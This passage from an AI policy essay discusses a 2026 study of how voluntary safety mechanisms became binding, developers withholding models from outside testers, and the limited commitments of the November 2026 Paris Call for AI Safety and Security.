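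*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers some historical support for starting this way. It examines fifty older safety and accountability mechanisms, from football referees to missile inspections, and finds that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and only later became law. But the paper's sample consists of mechanisms that lasted, so it provides little evidence of how often voluntary rules fade away. The paper says that independent evaluators at present "can look and warn, but not stop". It regards publication as only a first step, to be followed by a contract that lets an outsider stop a model, and then by a law.

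Developers can also withhold a model from testers, as Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A contract with fixed terms would make this harder, and governments could refuse to buy models that had not gone through the tests. Testing is also not really voluntary when officials keep a vague threat available, as they did in June. A law limiting emergency powers would help reduce this pressure.

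The newest international agreement adds little to the promises of 2023 and 2024. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful, since a flaw in one company's test environment may well exist in another's. The testing promise, much like the Seoul commitments, leaves each developer to decide when a test is appropriate.
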